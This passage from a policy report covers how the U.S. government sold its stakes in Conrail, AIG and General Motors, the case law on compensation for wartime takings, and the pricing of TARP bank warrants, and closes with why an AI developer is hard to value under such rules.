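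Conrail had been worth about $1.9 billion at the 1987 offering price, so its value had grown more than fivefold in ten years. The government did not necessarily lose the difference, because share prices in general had risen strongly, private owners had carried the risk, and the two rivals were paying extra for control of a railroad that each wanted to keep from the other. But the government had sold all its shares on one day and kept no claim on later gains except through taxes.

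CSX and Norfolk Southern divided most of the lines. Neither wanted the other to have sole control of northern New Jersey, the Philadelphia area or Detroit, so they kept the lines there under joint ownership. Conrail still runs nearly 1,200 miles of track in those areas for both railroads, according to Trains' *Five mind-blowing Conrail facts*. Norfolk Southern got much of the railroad it had tried to buy in 1985, but at a far higher price and with a large competitor in the same territory.

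## Selling the government's shares in AIG and General Motors

In October 2008 Congress had to set terms of sale before anyone knew what the government would own. The Conrail act had covered one company that the government had owned for a decade, but the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act created TARP to buy "troubled assets", which most legislators took to mean mortgage securities held by banks. Within a year the Treasury had used TARP to acquire most of the shares in General Motors and a large claim on AIG.

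### What the 2008 act required

*Rights; management; sale of troubled assets; revenues and sale proceeds*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows the Secretary of the Treasury to sell any asset acquired through the program "at any time", on terms and at a price the Secretary determines. The proceeds go toward reducing the public debt. The Treasury's power to make new commitments ended in October 2010, but it could keep its existing assets indefinitely. From July 2010, the Secretary had to report to Congress every six months on the money received.

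Section 113 of the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* directed the Treasury Secretary to hold assets until the market seemed best for selling them, and then to sell at a price expected to maximize the government's return. The Secretary judged when the market was best and what price would do this. The act set no end date, minimum price or method of sale, and the 2009 bills that would have added a deadline failed.

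Read literally, the act put the best price ahead of a quick sale, but the Treasury gave speed more weight. Herbert Allison, the assistant secretary in charge of TARP, told a House subcommittee that the department would dispose of its holdings "as soon as practicable" while protecting financial stability and taxpayers (*Written Testimony of Herbert M. Allison, Jr*, 2009). He did not say which aim would come first if a quick sale meant a low price.

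### How the Treasury used its votes

Allison described the government as a reluctant shareholder that would manage its investment and leave running the company to others. He argued that the government's daily involvement might lower the value of the shares and make it harder to return the company to private owners.

The Treasury wrote this policy into its agreements with Citigroup and General Motors. It would vote on directors, mergers, charter changes and a few other major matters. On most other questions it would cast its votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders cast theirs, as the Conrail act had required of rival railroads.

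The power to elect directors was a large exception to the Treasury's restraint. GAO counted ten government-designated directors out of thirteen at General Motors, and two out of thirteen at AIG. The General Motors voting agreement took effect only after the company's public offering, so for the first sixteen months the Treasury's restraint was a policy it could have dropped.

The government also imposed its main conditions before it stepped back. It replaced AIG's chief executive the day after the first loan, and it rejected General Motors' first recovery plan in 2009. General Motors agreed to use its best efforts to keep production in the United States at 90 percent or more of the level in its business plan, a promise that a private investor would have had little reason to ask for. A Treasury official also set the pay of the company's top staff.

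### AIG

#### From a trust to 92 percent

On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return, it received the right to preferred stock with almost 80 percent of the votes. It placed the stock in a trust for the Treasury's benefit. According to the Treasury Department's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), the bank appointed three trustees, none of whom could be an employee of the bank or the Treasury. They could vote the stock and could sell it with the bank's approval after consulting the Treasury.

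The trust kept the votes away from the officials who were lending AIG money, but the ordinary shares would still have been hard to sell. The Treasury had bought tens of billions of dollars of nonvoting preferred stock, and AIG still owed the Federal Reserve. Conrail's shares had been just as hard to sell until Congress cleared the government's other claims on the railroad.

AIG raised money by selling businesses. In March 2010 it agreed to sell AIA, its Asian life insurer, to the British company Prudential for $35.5 billion, but the deal collapsed. That October AIG sold two-thirds of AIA to the public in Hong Kong. It sold another foreign life insurer, ALICO, to MetLife for $15.5 billion.

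AIG, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve then simplified the government's claims on the company in a recapitalization completed on January 14, 2011. AIG repaid the Federal Reserve's credit line. The Treasury exchanged most of its preferred stock for about 1.09 billion ordinary shares and received another 563 million to replace the stock in the trust. The trust closed, and the Treasury now held 1.655 billion shares, or 92 percent of the company.

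The government prepared its exit by first increasing its ownership. It exchanged claims of a fixed amount for shares it could sell in batches to ordinary investors. This also increased its risk, because the value of the shares depended on the market. The Treasury has never made this exchange at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

#### Six offerings in nineteen months

The Treasury Department sold all its AIG shares through public offerings:

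| Offering | Shares sold | Proceeds | Price per share | Shares left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 200 million | $5.8 billion | $29.00 | 1,455 million |
| March 2012 | 207 million | $6.0 billion | $29.00 | 1,248 million |
| May 2012 | 188.5 million | $5.75 billion | $30.50 | 1,060 million |
| August 2012 | 188.5 million | $5.75 billion | $30.50 | 871 million |
| September 2012 | 636.9 million | $20.7 billion | $32.50 | 234 million |
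| December 2012 | 234.2 million | $7.6 billion | $32.50 | None |

The Treasury had committed $47.5 billion for the ordinary shares, or about $28.70 per share held after the recapitalization. It never sold below that price. AIG's shares fell sharply after the first offering, and by August 2011 they were worth half as much as at the start of the year. The Treasury sold nothing for ten months and resumed once it could get $29 again. This suggests it had a minimum price in mind, although the act did not require one.

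The September 2012 offering, then the largest sale of ordinary shares in American history, ended the government's majority and left it with about 16 percent of AIG. The Treasury Department's announcement of the last payment, *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*, put the average share price over all six offerings at $31.18. After that sale, the Treasury still held warrants for about 2.7 million shares, which AIG bought back in March 2013 for about $25 million.

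#### What the $22.7 billion gain counts

The Treasury reported that the government had recovered the full $182.3 billion committed to AIG and made $22.7 billion more. Most of the gain came from the Federal Reserve's part of the rescue:

| Form of support | Maximum commitment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve loans | $35.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Federal Reserve interests in AIA and ALICO | $25.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
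| Maiden Lane II and III | $52.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Treasury ordinary shares | $47.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Treasury preferred stock | $22.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $182.3 billion | $22.7 billion |

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up two companies, Maiden Lane II and III, to buy mortgage-related assets from AIG and its trading partners. Their $9.5 billion gain came from a recovery in the value of those assets and does not measure how well the Treasury sold its shares.

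Even the $4.1 billion gain on the shares depended on the Federal Reserve. The Treasury had paid nothing separately for the 563 million shares from the trust, because AIG had given them up in exchange for the Federal Reserve's loan. At the average price of $31.18, they brought in about $17.6 billion. The other 1.09 billion shares, for which the Treasury had paid the whole $47.5 billion out of TARP, brought in about $34.1 billion, a loss of more than $13 billion. Defenders of the rescue can fairly reply that the combined gain is the right figure for the rescue as a whole, because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve belong to the same government and the shares were part of the price of the loan.

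Critics also objected that the gain was too small for the risk. At the time of the last sale, the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget noted in *Treasury Sells Remaining Shares in AIG* that the Congressional Budget Office still put the cost of TARP's aid to AIG at $14 billion. The committee attributed the difference between the gain and this estimate to fair-value accounting, which charges the government for risk much as a private investor would. The shares outside TARP may also explain part of the difference, since TARP's own shares lost nearly $14 billion in cash.

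A gain of $22.7 billion on $182.3 billion is about 12.5 percent, or less than 3 percent a year over four years and three months. This understates the yearly return, because AIG did not owe the full amount for the whole period. Still, a private lender would have demanded much more from a company that was about to go bankrupt. The Treasury responded that it had acted to prevent a financial collapse. That was a good reason to make the loan, but the return was still low.

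The third objection concerned taxes. A company can normally use past losses to reduce its future taxes. The law limits this after a large change of ownership, but the Treasury had exempted companies whose stock it acquired. In February 2012, after concluding that it was consistently profitable again, AIG recognized nearly $20 billion in tax-related benefits, according to Insurance Journal's *Timeline of U.S. Government’s Rescue, Sale of AIG*. Critics considered the lost tax revenue a further subsidy that the $22.7 billion did not include.

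Supporters of the exemption replied that the limit exists to stop profitable companies from buying failed ones for their tax losses, and that a rescue is different. Lower future taxes also raised the value of AIG's shares, and the Treasury still owned about three-quarters of them that February. But on those shares the government was only trading later tax revenue for higher sale proceeds now, while the other shareholders kept their part of the benefit.

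#### The former shareholders' lawsuit

Maurice Greenberg had run AIG for decades, and his company Starr International was one of its largest shareholders before the rescue. In 2011 Starr sued the government in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the government had no right to demand almost 80 percent of AIG in exchange for a loan. ThinkAdvisor's *Court Rejects Greenberg Firm's AIG Case* (2017) put the shareholders' claimed loss at about $25 billion, more than the government's total reported gain.

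The court held that the Federal Reserve Act did not allow the government to take the shares, which made the acquisition an *illegal exaction*, meaning that officials had taken property without legal authority. But it awarded Starr nothing, because the judge reasoned that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and the shareholders would have been no better off.

Both sides appealed. On May 9, 2017, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that the shareholders had no standing because the claim belonged only to AIG, according to Justia's summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). AIG had declined to join the suit, according to Fox Business' *Appeals Court Vacates Ruling that Declared AIG Bailout Unlawful*. The court therefore set aside the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. It also upheld the rejection of Starr's separate claims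 about a *reverse stock split*, in which AIG had combined its shares into fewer ones.

Starr asked the Supreme Court to decide whether this rule on standing could block a constitutional claim for money. The Justice Department urged the justices not to hear the case in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), and they refused it on March 26, 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. The suit lasted more than six years and ended more than five years after the government sold its last AIG share.

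The result did not settle whether the Federal Reserve may take control of a company as a condition of an emergency loan. It also left shareholders in a weak position, because if the right to sue belongs to the company, directors whom the government may have helped choose decide whether to sue. Legislators who want former owners to be able to challenge the terms of federal control have to give them that right directly.

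### General Motors

The Treasury put $49.5 billion into General Motors, $13.4 billion of it before January 2009. When the new company emerged from bankruptcy in July 2009, the Treasury received 60.8 percent of its ordinary shares, $2.1 billion of preferred stock and a $6.7 billion note. Nearly $1 billion more remained as a loan to the old company. The ordinary shares therefore cost just under $40 billion. The Treasury gave their initial cost as $43.52 each, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

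General Motors repaid the $6.7 billion in April 2010, five years before it was due. The company used money from an escrow account, which it had filled from an earlier loan by the American and Canadian governments. The Treasury recovered cash, but the early repayment was weak evidence that the company was earning enough to pay its debts.

#### The offering of November 2010

GAO's *TARP* (2011) explains how the first sale came about. General Motors chose the date, and the Treasury decided how many of its own shares to offer. Both preferred to sell in November, before trading thinned for the holidays. The company also expected weaker fourth-quarter results, which it disclosed to investors. Creditors of the old General Motors were due to receive 10 percent of the new company's shares early in 2011 and might sell them immediately. Ford's share price had risen almost 50 percent since the end of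 August, which showed that investors wanted shares in car companies.

The Treasury hired the investment bank Lazard as its adviser and negotiated a fee of 0.75 percent for the banks that ran the offering. Sellers normally paid 2 to 3 percent for an offering of this size, so the lower fee saved at least $170 million on sales of about $13.6 billion. The banks that ran the Conrail offering had received more than 4 percent.

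The Treasury sold 412 million General Motors shares at $33 each and received $13.5 billion after fees. The sale cut its stake from 60.8 to 33.3 percent, ending its majority. Over the following month the shares traded at an average of $34.03, 3 percent above the offering price, so the first buyers gained little at the Treasury's expense. By comparison, Conrail's shares had gained about 10 percent on their first day.

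Some of the Treasury's instructions had more to do with politics than with price. The Treasury asked the banks to focus on North American investors and not to let any single investor or group buy a disproportionate share. A private seller would usually have taken the best offers, wherever they came from.

#### Working out the break-even price

By mid-December 2010 the Treasury had received $23.1 billion from General Motors, as the Treasury Department's *General Motors Repays Taxpayers $2.1 Billion, Completing Repurchase of Treasury Preferred Stock* shows. This included the offering, the loan repayment, the preferred stock, which the company had just bought back, and $0.8 billion of interest and dividends. The Treasury still had 500,065,254 shares. To recover everything it had put in, it needed:

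($49.5 billion − $23.1 billion) ÷ 500 million shares = about $53 a share

GAO's break-even price was about $54 a share, because it left out the interest and dividends. Before the offering, GAO had estimated about $45. The Treasury then sold 412 million shares for roughly $12 less than that. To make up the shortfall of about $5 billion, it needed about $10 more for each of its remaining 500 million shares.

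Every later sale below the break-even price raised it again:

| Date | Recovered so far | Still to recover | Shares left | Break-even price | Price at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | $23.1 billion | $26.4 billion | 500 million | $53 | About $34 |
| December 2012 | $28.7 billion | $20.8 billion | 300 million | $69 | $27.50 |
| November 2013 | $38.4 billion | $11.1 billion | 31 million | $357 | About $39 |

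The break-even price is a poor guide to selling, as the last row shows. Nobody expected General Motors' shares to reach $357, and the Treasury would have been foolish to wait for it. Its past losses were the same whether or not it sold, so the decision should have depended on whether the remaining shares were likely to gain enough to justify holding them longer.

#### The repurchase and the trading plans

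The Treasury had agreed not to sell more shares for 180 days after the offering, until May 2011. It then kept its shares for another nineteen months. On December 19, 2012, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Intent to Fully Exit GM Investment* (2012) set out a plan to sell its remaining shares within twelve to fifteen months, if market conditions allowed. General Motors would buy back 200 million shares at $27.50 each, for $5.5 billion. The Treasury would sell the other 300 million gradually, starting in January 2013.

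The Treasury made these sales through written trading plans, in which a seller gives a broker instructions in advance. Because the instructions are set in advance, buyers have less reason to suspect that the seller is acting on bad news it has heard from the company, and officials do not have to defend each day's price. The Treasury sold 70.2 million GM shares under its third plan and started a final plan for the last 31.1 million in November 2013, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Updated Timing on Exit of GM Investment*.

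Opponents of a fixed sale date had warned in 2009 that buyers would wait for the deadline and offer less. The Treasury announced a three-month period for its final sale of General Motors shares but kept the right to delay, and the company's share price rose more than 40 percent in 2013. One company in a rising market is weak evidence, but an announced exit does not always depress the price.

The Treasury sold its last General Motors shares on December 9, 2013. It had recovered $39 billion and lost $10.5 billion, according to The Columbian's *Government sells remaining stake in GM, loses $10.5B on bailout* (2013). General Motors had $26.8 billion in cash that day, and a reporter asked whether the company should pay more. Treasury officials answered that most of the rescue money had become shares. As a shareholder, the government could get only what its shares were worth and could not demand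 the rest of its money as a lender could.

A later report by TARP's special inspector general, *Treasury Significantly Loosened Executive Pay Limits Resulting in Excessive Pay* (2014), put the loss at $11.159 billion. About $10.3 billion of this was the loss on the shares. The other $826 million was still owed on the loan to the old company, and the Treasury wrote it off in March 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers’ bill for GM bailout* (2014). The Treasury's own figure of $10.5 billion was lower mainly because it counted interest and dividends as money recovered.

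The Treasury said in its defense that it had never meant to make a profit. Secretary Jacob Lew said that the country would have lost more than a million jobs without the rescue. PBS NewsHour's *U.S. sells the last of its General Motors stocks* (2013) cited a Center for Automotive Research study, which estimated that saving General Motors and Chrysler had avoided $105 billion in lost taxes and other payments. Such estimates depend on how many workers and factories would have stayed idle after a collapse. In the House Oversight Committee's *Issa and Jordan Statement on Treasury Exit of GM Stock* (2013), the Republican chairmen Darrell Issa and Jim Jordan objected that the rescue had taught large companies to expect help after bad decisions. Both arguments concern the decision to save the company and do not show whether the Treasury sold at the right time, since the jobs would have been safe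 whether it sold in 2010 or 2013.

#### Would waiting have paid?

The Treasury waited to sell more than half of its General Motors shares, and received only slightly more than they had been worth in April 2011. Late that month, shortly before the Treasury could sell again, the stock traded at $31.27, making the 500 million remaining shares worth $15.6 billion. The Treasury eventually received about $15.8 billion for them, $5.5 billion from the company and roughly $10.3 billion from the market. Waiting probably helped somewhat, because selling so many shares at once in 2011 would have lowered the price. But it also kept the government among the company's owners for another two and a half years.

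In hindsight, the Treasury would have received more by keeping all 912 million shares longer. Selling them at $40 in December 2013 would have raised about $36.5 billion, some $7 billion more than it received, though it would still have lost money on the shares. This assumes that investors would have paid $40 even with the government's entire 61 percent stake up for sale at once. Officials in 2010 could not have known that the price would fall below $28 by the end of 2012 and then recover. General Motors' shares did not reach the $53 that the Treasury needed until early 2021.

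The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) accepted that a wish to end government ownership quickly might justify the low price of the first sale, but complained that nobody could check whether it did. At different times the Treasury had said that it wanted to save jobs, earn the best return for taxpayers and return the company to private owners as fast as possible. It had not ranked these aims, so almost any sale could count as a success.

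The panel saw the same problem in the sale of Chrysler Financial, the carmaker's lending business. According to The Truth About Cars' *TARP Oversight Report* (2011), the panel thought that the Treasury might have given up a possible gain to exit quickly, and that the private owner, Cerberus, profited from the Treasury's hurry.

GAO also said the Treasury's goals were reasonable but could conflict. Treasury officials said they had no strict formula for balancing these goals, and that the number of shares to sell in 2010 was a judgment call the Secretary made on the advice of staff. GAO wanted the Treasury to explain its strategy as openly as it could. The Treasury replied that publishing details, such as how many shares it had considered selling, could move the market against it. That is a sound reason to keep a planned sale secret, but officials could still rank their goals beforehand or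 explain their choice afterwards.

#### What government ownership cost the company

The limit on pay was the clearest burden on General Motors. In February 2009 President Obama announced a $500,000 limit on pay for top executives at companies receiving exceptional help. Anything above that would be in stock they could not cash in until the company had repaid taxpayers. The Treasury appointed a Special Master, Kenneth Feinberg, to set the pay of the 25 best-paid employees at each of seven companies. He generally aimed for the middle of what similar employees earned elsewhere.

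The Treasury reported in 2010 that 84 percent of the top executives covered by the Special Master's 2009 pay decisions at five companies were still there when he made the next year's decisions. This suggests that the pay limits were not severe, since severe limits should have led many executives to leave. But few companies were hiring then, and some executives had left before the first decisions.

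By 2013 the limits on pay were much looser. SIGTARP found that 16 of 47 top employees at General Motors and the lender Ally had cash salaries above $500,000, three times as many as in 2009. Nine General Motors employees received raises totaling $3 million. SIGTARP argued that the Treasury had kept pay competitive so that the companies could repay taxpayers in full, but continued to do so when they were not repaying in full. It overlooked the shares that the Treasury still held. Losing a good manager could lower their value, even if the government had no hope of recovering its earlier losses. The stronger criticism is that the Treasury approved the companies' proposals without independent analysis, so it could not show that the raises were necessary.

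After General Motors bought back some of its shares from the Treasury in December 2012, the Treasury lifted its ban on corporate jets and dropped some reporting requirements but kept the limits on executive pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance* (2013). Those limits gave the company's executives a personal reason to want the government out, and the company spent $5.5 billion on the repurchase to speed the government's exit.

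The damage to the company's reputation is harder to measure. Critics called it "Government Motors", and the company said repeatedly that some buyers avoided its cars because they objected to the rescue. On the day of the last sale, Mark Reuss, its North American president, predicted that the government's departure would help sales, especially of pickup trucks. Company officials said investors had also asked about government involvement before the 2010 offering. None of these accounts includes an estimate of the lost sales. By the last sale, General Motors had been profitable for fifteen quarters in a row, earning almost $20 billion, so the damage did not prevent its recovery.

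## Valuing a firm when control ends

The value of a company at the end of federal control can mean any of four sums. *Rent* is what the government owes the owners for using their business. The *repair account* is what one side owes the other for damage or improvements found when the company is returned. The *sale price* is what buyers pay if the government sells the company or its shares. The *public balance* is what taxpayers gained or lost overall.

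The form of control decides which of these sums matter. The railroad owners of 1920 had claims for rent and repairs, but there was no sale price because the railroads were not sold. The Treasury owed no rent for General Motors because it owned shares in the company. The sums are easy to confuse. For example, the break-even price of the Treasury's General Motors shares was part of the public balance and did not indicate what the shares would sell for.

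### Rent for the period of control

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The government normally pays the market price for property it keeps. The use of a business for a year or two is harder to price, and the Supreme Court worked out most of the rules in cases from the Second World War.

In June 1942 the government took over about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors had leased for twenty years to store car parts. A jury awarded the company $38,597.86 for the first year, which was roughly the going rent for empty floor space and slightly less than the rent General Motors still owed its landlord. The company offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving out and lost more than $31,000 worth of fixtures, but the trial judge excluded the evidence.

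In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury should have asked what a long-term tenant would charge for short-term use of the building. Such a tenant would want more than the ordinary rent, because it would have to empty the building and later fill it again. The company could therefore use moving costs as evidence of the rent, but could not claim them separately. If the government owed only the ordinary rent, the Court reasoned, it could take a building one year at a time and renew whenever it liked while the owner's other losses mounted.

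The Army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and kept it until March 1946. It retained most of the 180 employees to wash soldiers' clothes, and the family had to stop serving its own customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the owners asked the U.S. Supreme Court for the difference between the property's market value when the Army took it and when the Army gave it back. The Court refused because an owner whose property had kept its value would then receive nothing for years of use. It approved a rent of $70,000 a year, which covered taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the value of the buildings and machines.

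#### Lost customers

The owners also wanted payment for their customers, who had presumably found other laundries. When the government takes business property permanently, it usually owes nothing for customers, since the owner can move the business and try to keep them. The Kimballs could not do that, because if they had built a second laundry, the Army might have returned the first one at the end of any year and left them with two. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that the government had to pay what a buyer would have paid for the use of those customers during the occupation. In dissent, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Army had never used them. The majority answered that compensation depends on what the owner lost, whether or not the government gained it.

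Under the ruling, owners could recover only the value of their customers during the occupation. The Court suggested estimating this from what those customers would have added to income each year. An owner whose customers never come back seems to bear the later loss. Owners also had to prove with solid evidence that a buyer would have paid for the customers at all. Unusually high past earnings or records of money spent on winning customers would help. The Court added that even a business losing money could have valuable customers, and that its gross income might then be the better measure.

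#### Operating losses

A company may lose money while the government runs it. During the 1943 seizure of the coal mines, the Pewee Coal Company's mine lost $36,128.96. The Court of Claims awarded the company $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the court attributed to government operation. Most of that award covered higher wages under a War Labor Board decision. Pewee had not asked for rent and did not appeal for the rest of its loss, but the government appealed the entire award.

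In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four, but the five justices disagreed about the reason. Justice Hugo Black and three others said that the government, like any other proprietor, takes the profits and bears the losses of a business it runs, even if the owner would have lost more running it. Justice Stanley Reed, who cast the fifth vote, thought the government owed only for losses that its own acts had caused. He warned that Black's rule would be disastrous when the government had to take over a railroad or a mine that had been losing money for years.

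Suppose a mine would have lost $10 million in private hands and loses $12 million under federal control. The government would owe the owner $12 million under Black's rule and $2 million under Reed's. Since only four of the nine justices accepted Black's rule, the owner of a loss-making company cannot count on it. Both opinions allowed the owner and the government to agree on different terms.

#### When a formula does not bind the government

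A statute can replace these rules with a formula, as Congress did with the standard return for railroads. But the formula did not guarantee the small Marion & Rye Valley Railway anything. Although President Wilson's proclamation formally covered the railway, the Director General never ran it, and the company kept its own earnings. Referees still awarded it $14,425.94 for six months of federal control, based on its past income.

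In *Marion & Rye Valley Railway v. United States* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a judgment awarding the company nothing. The standard return was only the most the President could agree to pay. A company without an agreement had to prove what it had lost, and this one had lost nothing. The referees had assumed that the government owed a fair rent, though they admitted that probably nobody would have rented the railroad. For a formula to protect owners, the law must therefore require the government to pay it when negotiations fail.

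Taxes also leave owners with less of the rent than they might expect. The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled that compensation for the wartime use of a company's facilities was ordinary income, not a capital gain.

### Damage and improvements found at the return

In addition to the rent, the jury in the Kimball case awarded $45,776.03 for damage to the plant and machinery beyond ordinary wear. The Court approved both payments, reasoning that an ordinary tenant's rent covers normal wear, which both sides can foresee. The tenant pays for unusual damage at the end because nobody can know the amount in advance. General Motors could likewise claim compensation for its ruined fixtures on top of the rent, whether the government had used or destroyed them.

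The main risk is paying the owner twice for wear, or not at all. If the rent already covers wear on machines with a ten-year life, the owner should not collect again because they are three years older. If the rent is based on the government replacing worn parts, and it does not, the owner has a further claim. The railroads' maintenance claims were largely about which wear the rent already covered.

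None of these cases involved property that the government had improved. The Federal Control Act made the railroads pay for improvements. That works if the owner would have bought the improvement anyway, but it is harsh if the government ordered something that only the government needed.

### The price when the government sells

The price of a firm depends on how the government sells it, so a sale does not settle what the firm is worth. The best evidence of this comes from the warrants that banks gave the Treasury in the financial crisis.

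#### Selling warrants back to banks

The Treasury received ten-year warrants from 282 publicly traded banks when it invested in them. Each bank's warrants let the Treasury buy ordinary shares worth 15 percent of the investment, at the average market price over the twenty trading days before the Treasury approved the deal. A bank that repaid the investment had the right to buy its warrants back at fair market value.

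Warrants of this length rarely traded, so the two sides had to estimate their value. The main uncertainty was how much the bank's share price would move. Larger movements make a warrant more valuable because its holder gains if the price rises a great deal but can lose no more than the warrant itself if it falls. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *TARP Repayments, Including the Repurchase of Stock Warrants* (2009) gives the example of a one-year warrant to buy a share at $150 when the share trades at $100. The warrant is worth $1.59 if the share price typically varies by 30 percent a year, and $10.91 if it varies by 60 percent.

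By early July 2009, eleven small banks had bought back their warrants from the Treasury for a total of $18.7 million, about 66 percent of the panel's best estimate of their value, $28.2 million. The panel warned that the same discount on all the Treasury's bank warrants would cost taxpayers $2.7 billion.

This finding has limits. The eleven sales covered less than a quarter of one percent of the warrants by value. The banks' shares did not trade much, and buyers normally pay less for a warrant that is hard to resell, but the panel did not lower its estimates to reflect this. Its estimates for the whole portfolio ranged from $4.7 billion to $12.3 billion, depending only on how much it assumed share prices would move. One of the eleven banks, FirstMerit, paid 18 percent more than the panel's estimate.

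A February 2009 law also left the Treasury little reason to hold out for a better offer, because it required the Treasury to sell a bank's warrants once the bank repaid. Congress made the sale optional in May, and prices then improved. *Statement of Kevin R. Puvalowski* (2010) reports that TARP's special inspector general audited the first 33 repurchases and found 20 at or above the Treasury's own estimate and nine slightly below it.

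Large banks raised their offers during the negotiations. Goldman Sachs first offered $600 million and paid $1.1 billion five weeks later. American Express first offered $260 million. The Treasury had estimated $280 million but told the company almost nothing about that estimate. American Express then offered $340 million, and the Treasury accepted.

The Treasury told some banks, but not others, roughly what it would accept, and it kept almost no record of the conversations. Its committee on warrants first approved an offer of $900 million from Morgan Stanley. The assistant secretary had the analysis redone because the bank's share price had risen, and then spoke to the bank by phone. The bank's officials came away believing they had to offer $950 million or face an auction, so they offered that amount. The assistant secretary denied having named a figure. The call may have earned taxpayers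 $50 million, but Puvalowski pointed out that nobody could check why one bank got a target price and another did not.

#### Auctions

If a bank and the Treasury could not agree, the Treasury usually auctioned the warrants. The bank could bid along with everyone else. Bidders stated how many warrants they wanted and at what price, and all the winners paid the same price, the highest at which the Treasury could sell everything. In December 2009, for example, it sold 12.6 million Capital One warrants at $11.75 each, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Analysis of Warrant Auction Results* (2010).

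An auction does not always raise more than a negotiation. The auction of JPMorgan Chase's warrants raised about $950 million, some $50 million less than the Treasury had estimated. But a government that sells by auction is hard to accuse of favoritism, and the sale produces a public price that later negotiators can use. American Banker's *Tarp Report Shows Value of Warrants* quoted an observer who expected published auction results to narrow the gap between negotiated and auction prices.

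By the end of 2012, the Treasury had received $5.4 billion from warrant auctions and $3.8 billion from 121 repurchases, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Warrant Disposition Report* (2012). The banks' first offers for the repurchased warrants had totaled $2.4 billion, but first offers are a weak benchmark, since a bank that expects to bargain will start low. The Treasury's three sets of estimates, which ranged from $3.0 billion to $3.6 billion, are a better one.

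Either side could also have demanded an appraisal. Each would have chosen an appraiser, and if the two appraisers disagreed, they would have chosen a third. The price would have been the average of the three figures, unless the highest or lowest was more than twice as far from the middle figure as the other was. That figure would then have been excluded. With appraisals of $70 million, $82 million and $120 million, for example, the $120 million figure would be excluded and the price would be $76 million. This rule discourages an appraiser from naming an extreme figure to pull up the average. No bank had formally invoked the procedure by the end of 2012, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. It may still have encouraged both sides to settle.

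#### Public offerings

Governments that sell whole companies often set the price too low on purpose. In *From State to Market*, a review of research on such sales around the world, Megginson and Netter (2001) found that this underpricing gave buyers in public offerings unusually large short-run gains. A quick profit pleases the many voters who buy shares, and it encourages investors to return if the government plans more sales. *Share issue privatizations as financial means to political and economic ends* (Jones et al., 1999) examines how politics affected the price and the choice of buyers in 630 offerings across 59 countries, which raised more than $446 billion.

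Some research finds that the average first-day gain is about the same for privatized companies as for private companies selling shares for the first time, so a gain like Conrail's does not show that politics lowered the price. A small first-day gain also doesn't prove that the government got full value. Megginson, Nash and colleagues examined 158 offerings in 33 countries between 1981 and 1997 in *The long-run return to investors in share issue privatization*. Investors who bought at the first market price, after any initial jump, still did better than the market as a whole over one, three and five years, so even that price was, on average, lower than later results justified.

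A government that sells its shares in steps can benefit if the price rises after the first sale, because it still owns some of them. It also bears the risk of a fall, as the Treasury did with AIG in 2011. If the aim is to attract small investors, giving bonus shares to people who keep their holdings seems to be cheaper than setting a low price for everyone, and it discourages buyers from selling on the first day.

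### The public's gain or loss

Whether the public gains or loses money depends heavily on how one counts risk. Suppose the Treasury lends a failing company $100 million for one year at 8 percent interest. The company has a 90 percent chance of repaying $108 million and a 10 percent chance of failing, in which case the Treasury recovers only $40 million. On average, the Treasury gets back $101.2 million. It borrows the money at 1 percent, but private investors would want an average return of 10 percent on such a risky loan.

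| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, if the company repays | $108 million − $101 million | Gain of $7 million |
| Expected value at the Treasury's interest rate | $101.2 million ÷ 1.01 − $100 million | Gain of $0.2 million |
| Fair value | $101.2 million ÷ 1.10 − $100 million | Loss of $8 million |

*Fair-value accounting* estimates what private investors would have paid for the loan on the day the Treasury made it. They would have paid $92 million, so the company received an $8 million subsidy, even if it later repays in full. The $7 million cash gain is also real, but it shows only that the loan's risk turned out well.

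Opponents of fair-value accounting argue that the Treasury borrows at 1 percent, so the method counts a cost the Treasury never pays. Supporters reply that taxpayers bear the risk even if no one charges them for it. Companies mostly fail in recessions, when taxpayers can least afford the loss, which is also why private investors demand such high returns. Supporters have the better case when Congress is deciding whether to make the loan. After the loan has ended, the simpler question is what it cost, and the cash result measures that.

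Chrysler's rescue in 1980 shows how the accounting method can change whether a rescue looks profitable. The government guaranteed $1.2 billion of loans and received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each, when the shares sold for about $5. Chrysler recovered, repaid the loans early and bought the warrants at auction in 1983 for $311 million. That sum looked like pure profit because federal budgets at the time recorded no cost for a guarantee unless the borrower defaulted. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that nobody had estimated the cost of the guarantee in 1980, so nobody can tell whether $311 million was enough to compensate the government for the risk.

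### Why an AI developer is hard to price

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A payment capped at average past operating income would give the owners of such a company little or nothing. Yet investors value leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars or more because they expect large profits later.

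Congress's 1918 exception for railroads whose past income was an unfair measure also covered "undeveloped or abnormal conditions". A fast-growing developer fits that description well, but the exception let the President pay what he found just and included no method for calculating the amount.

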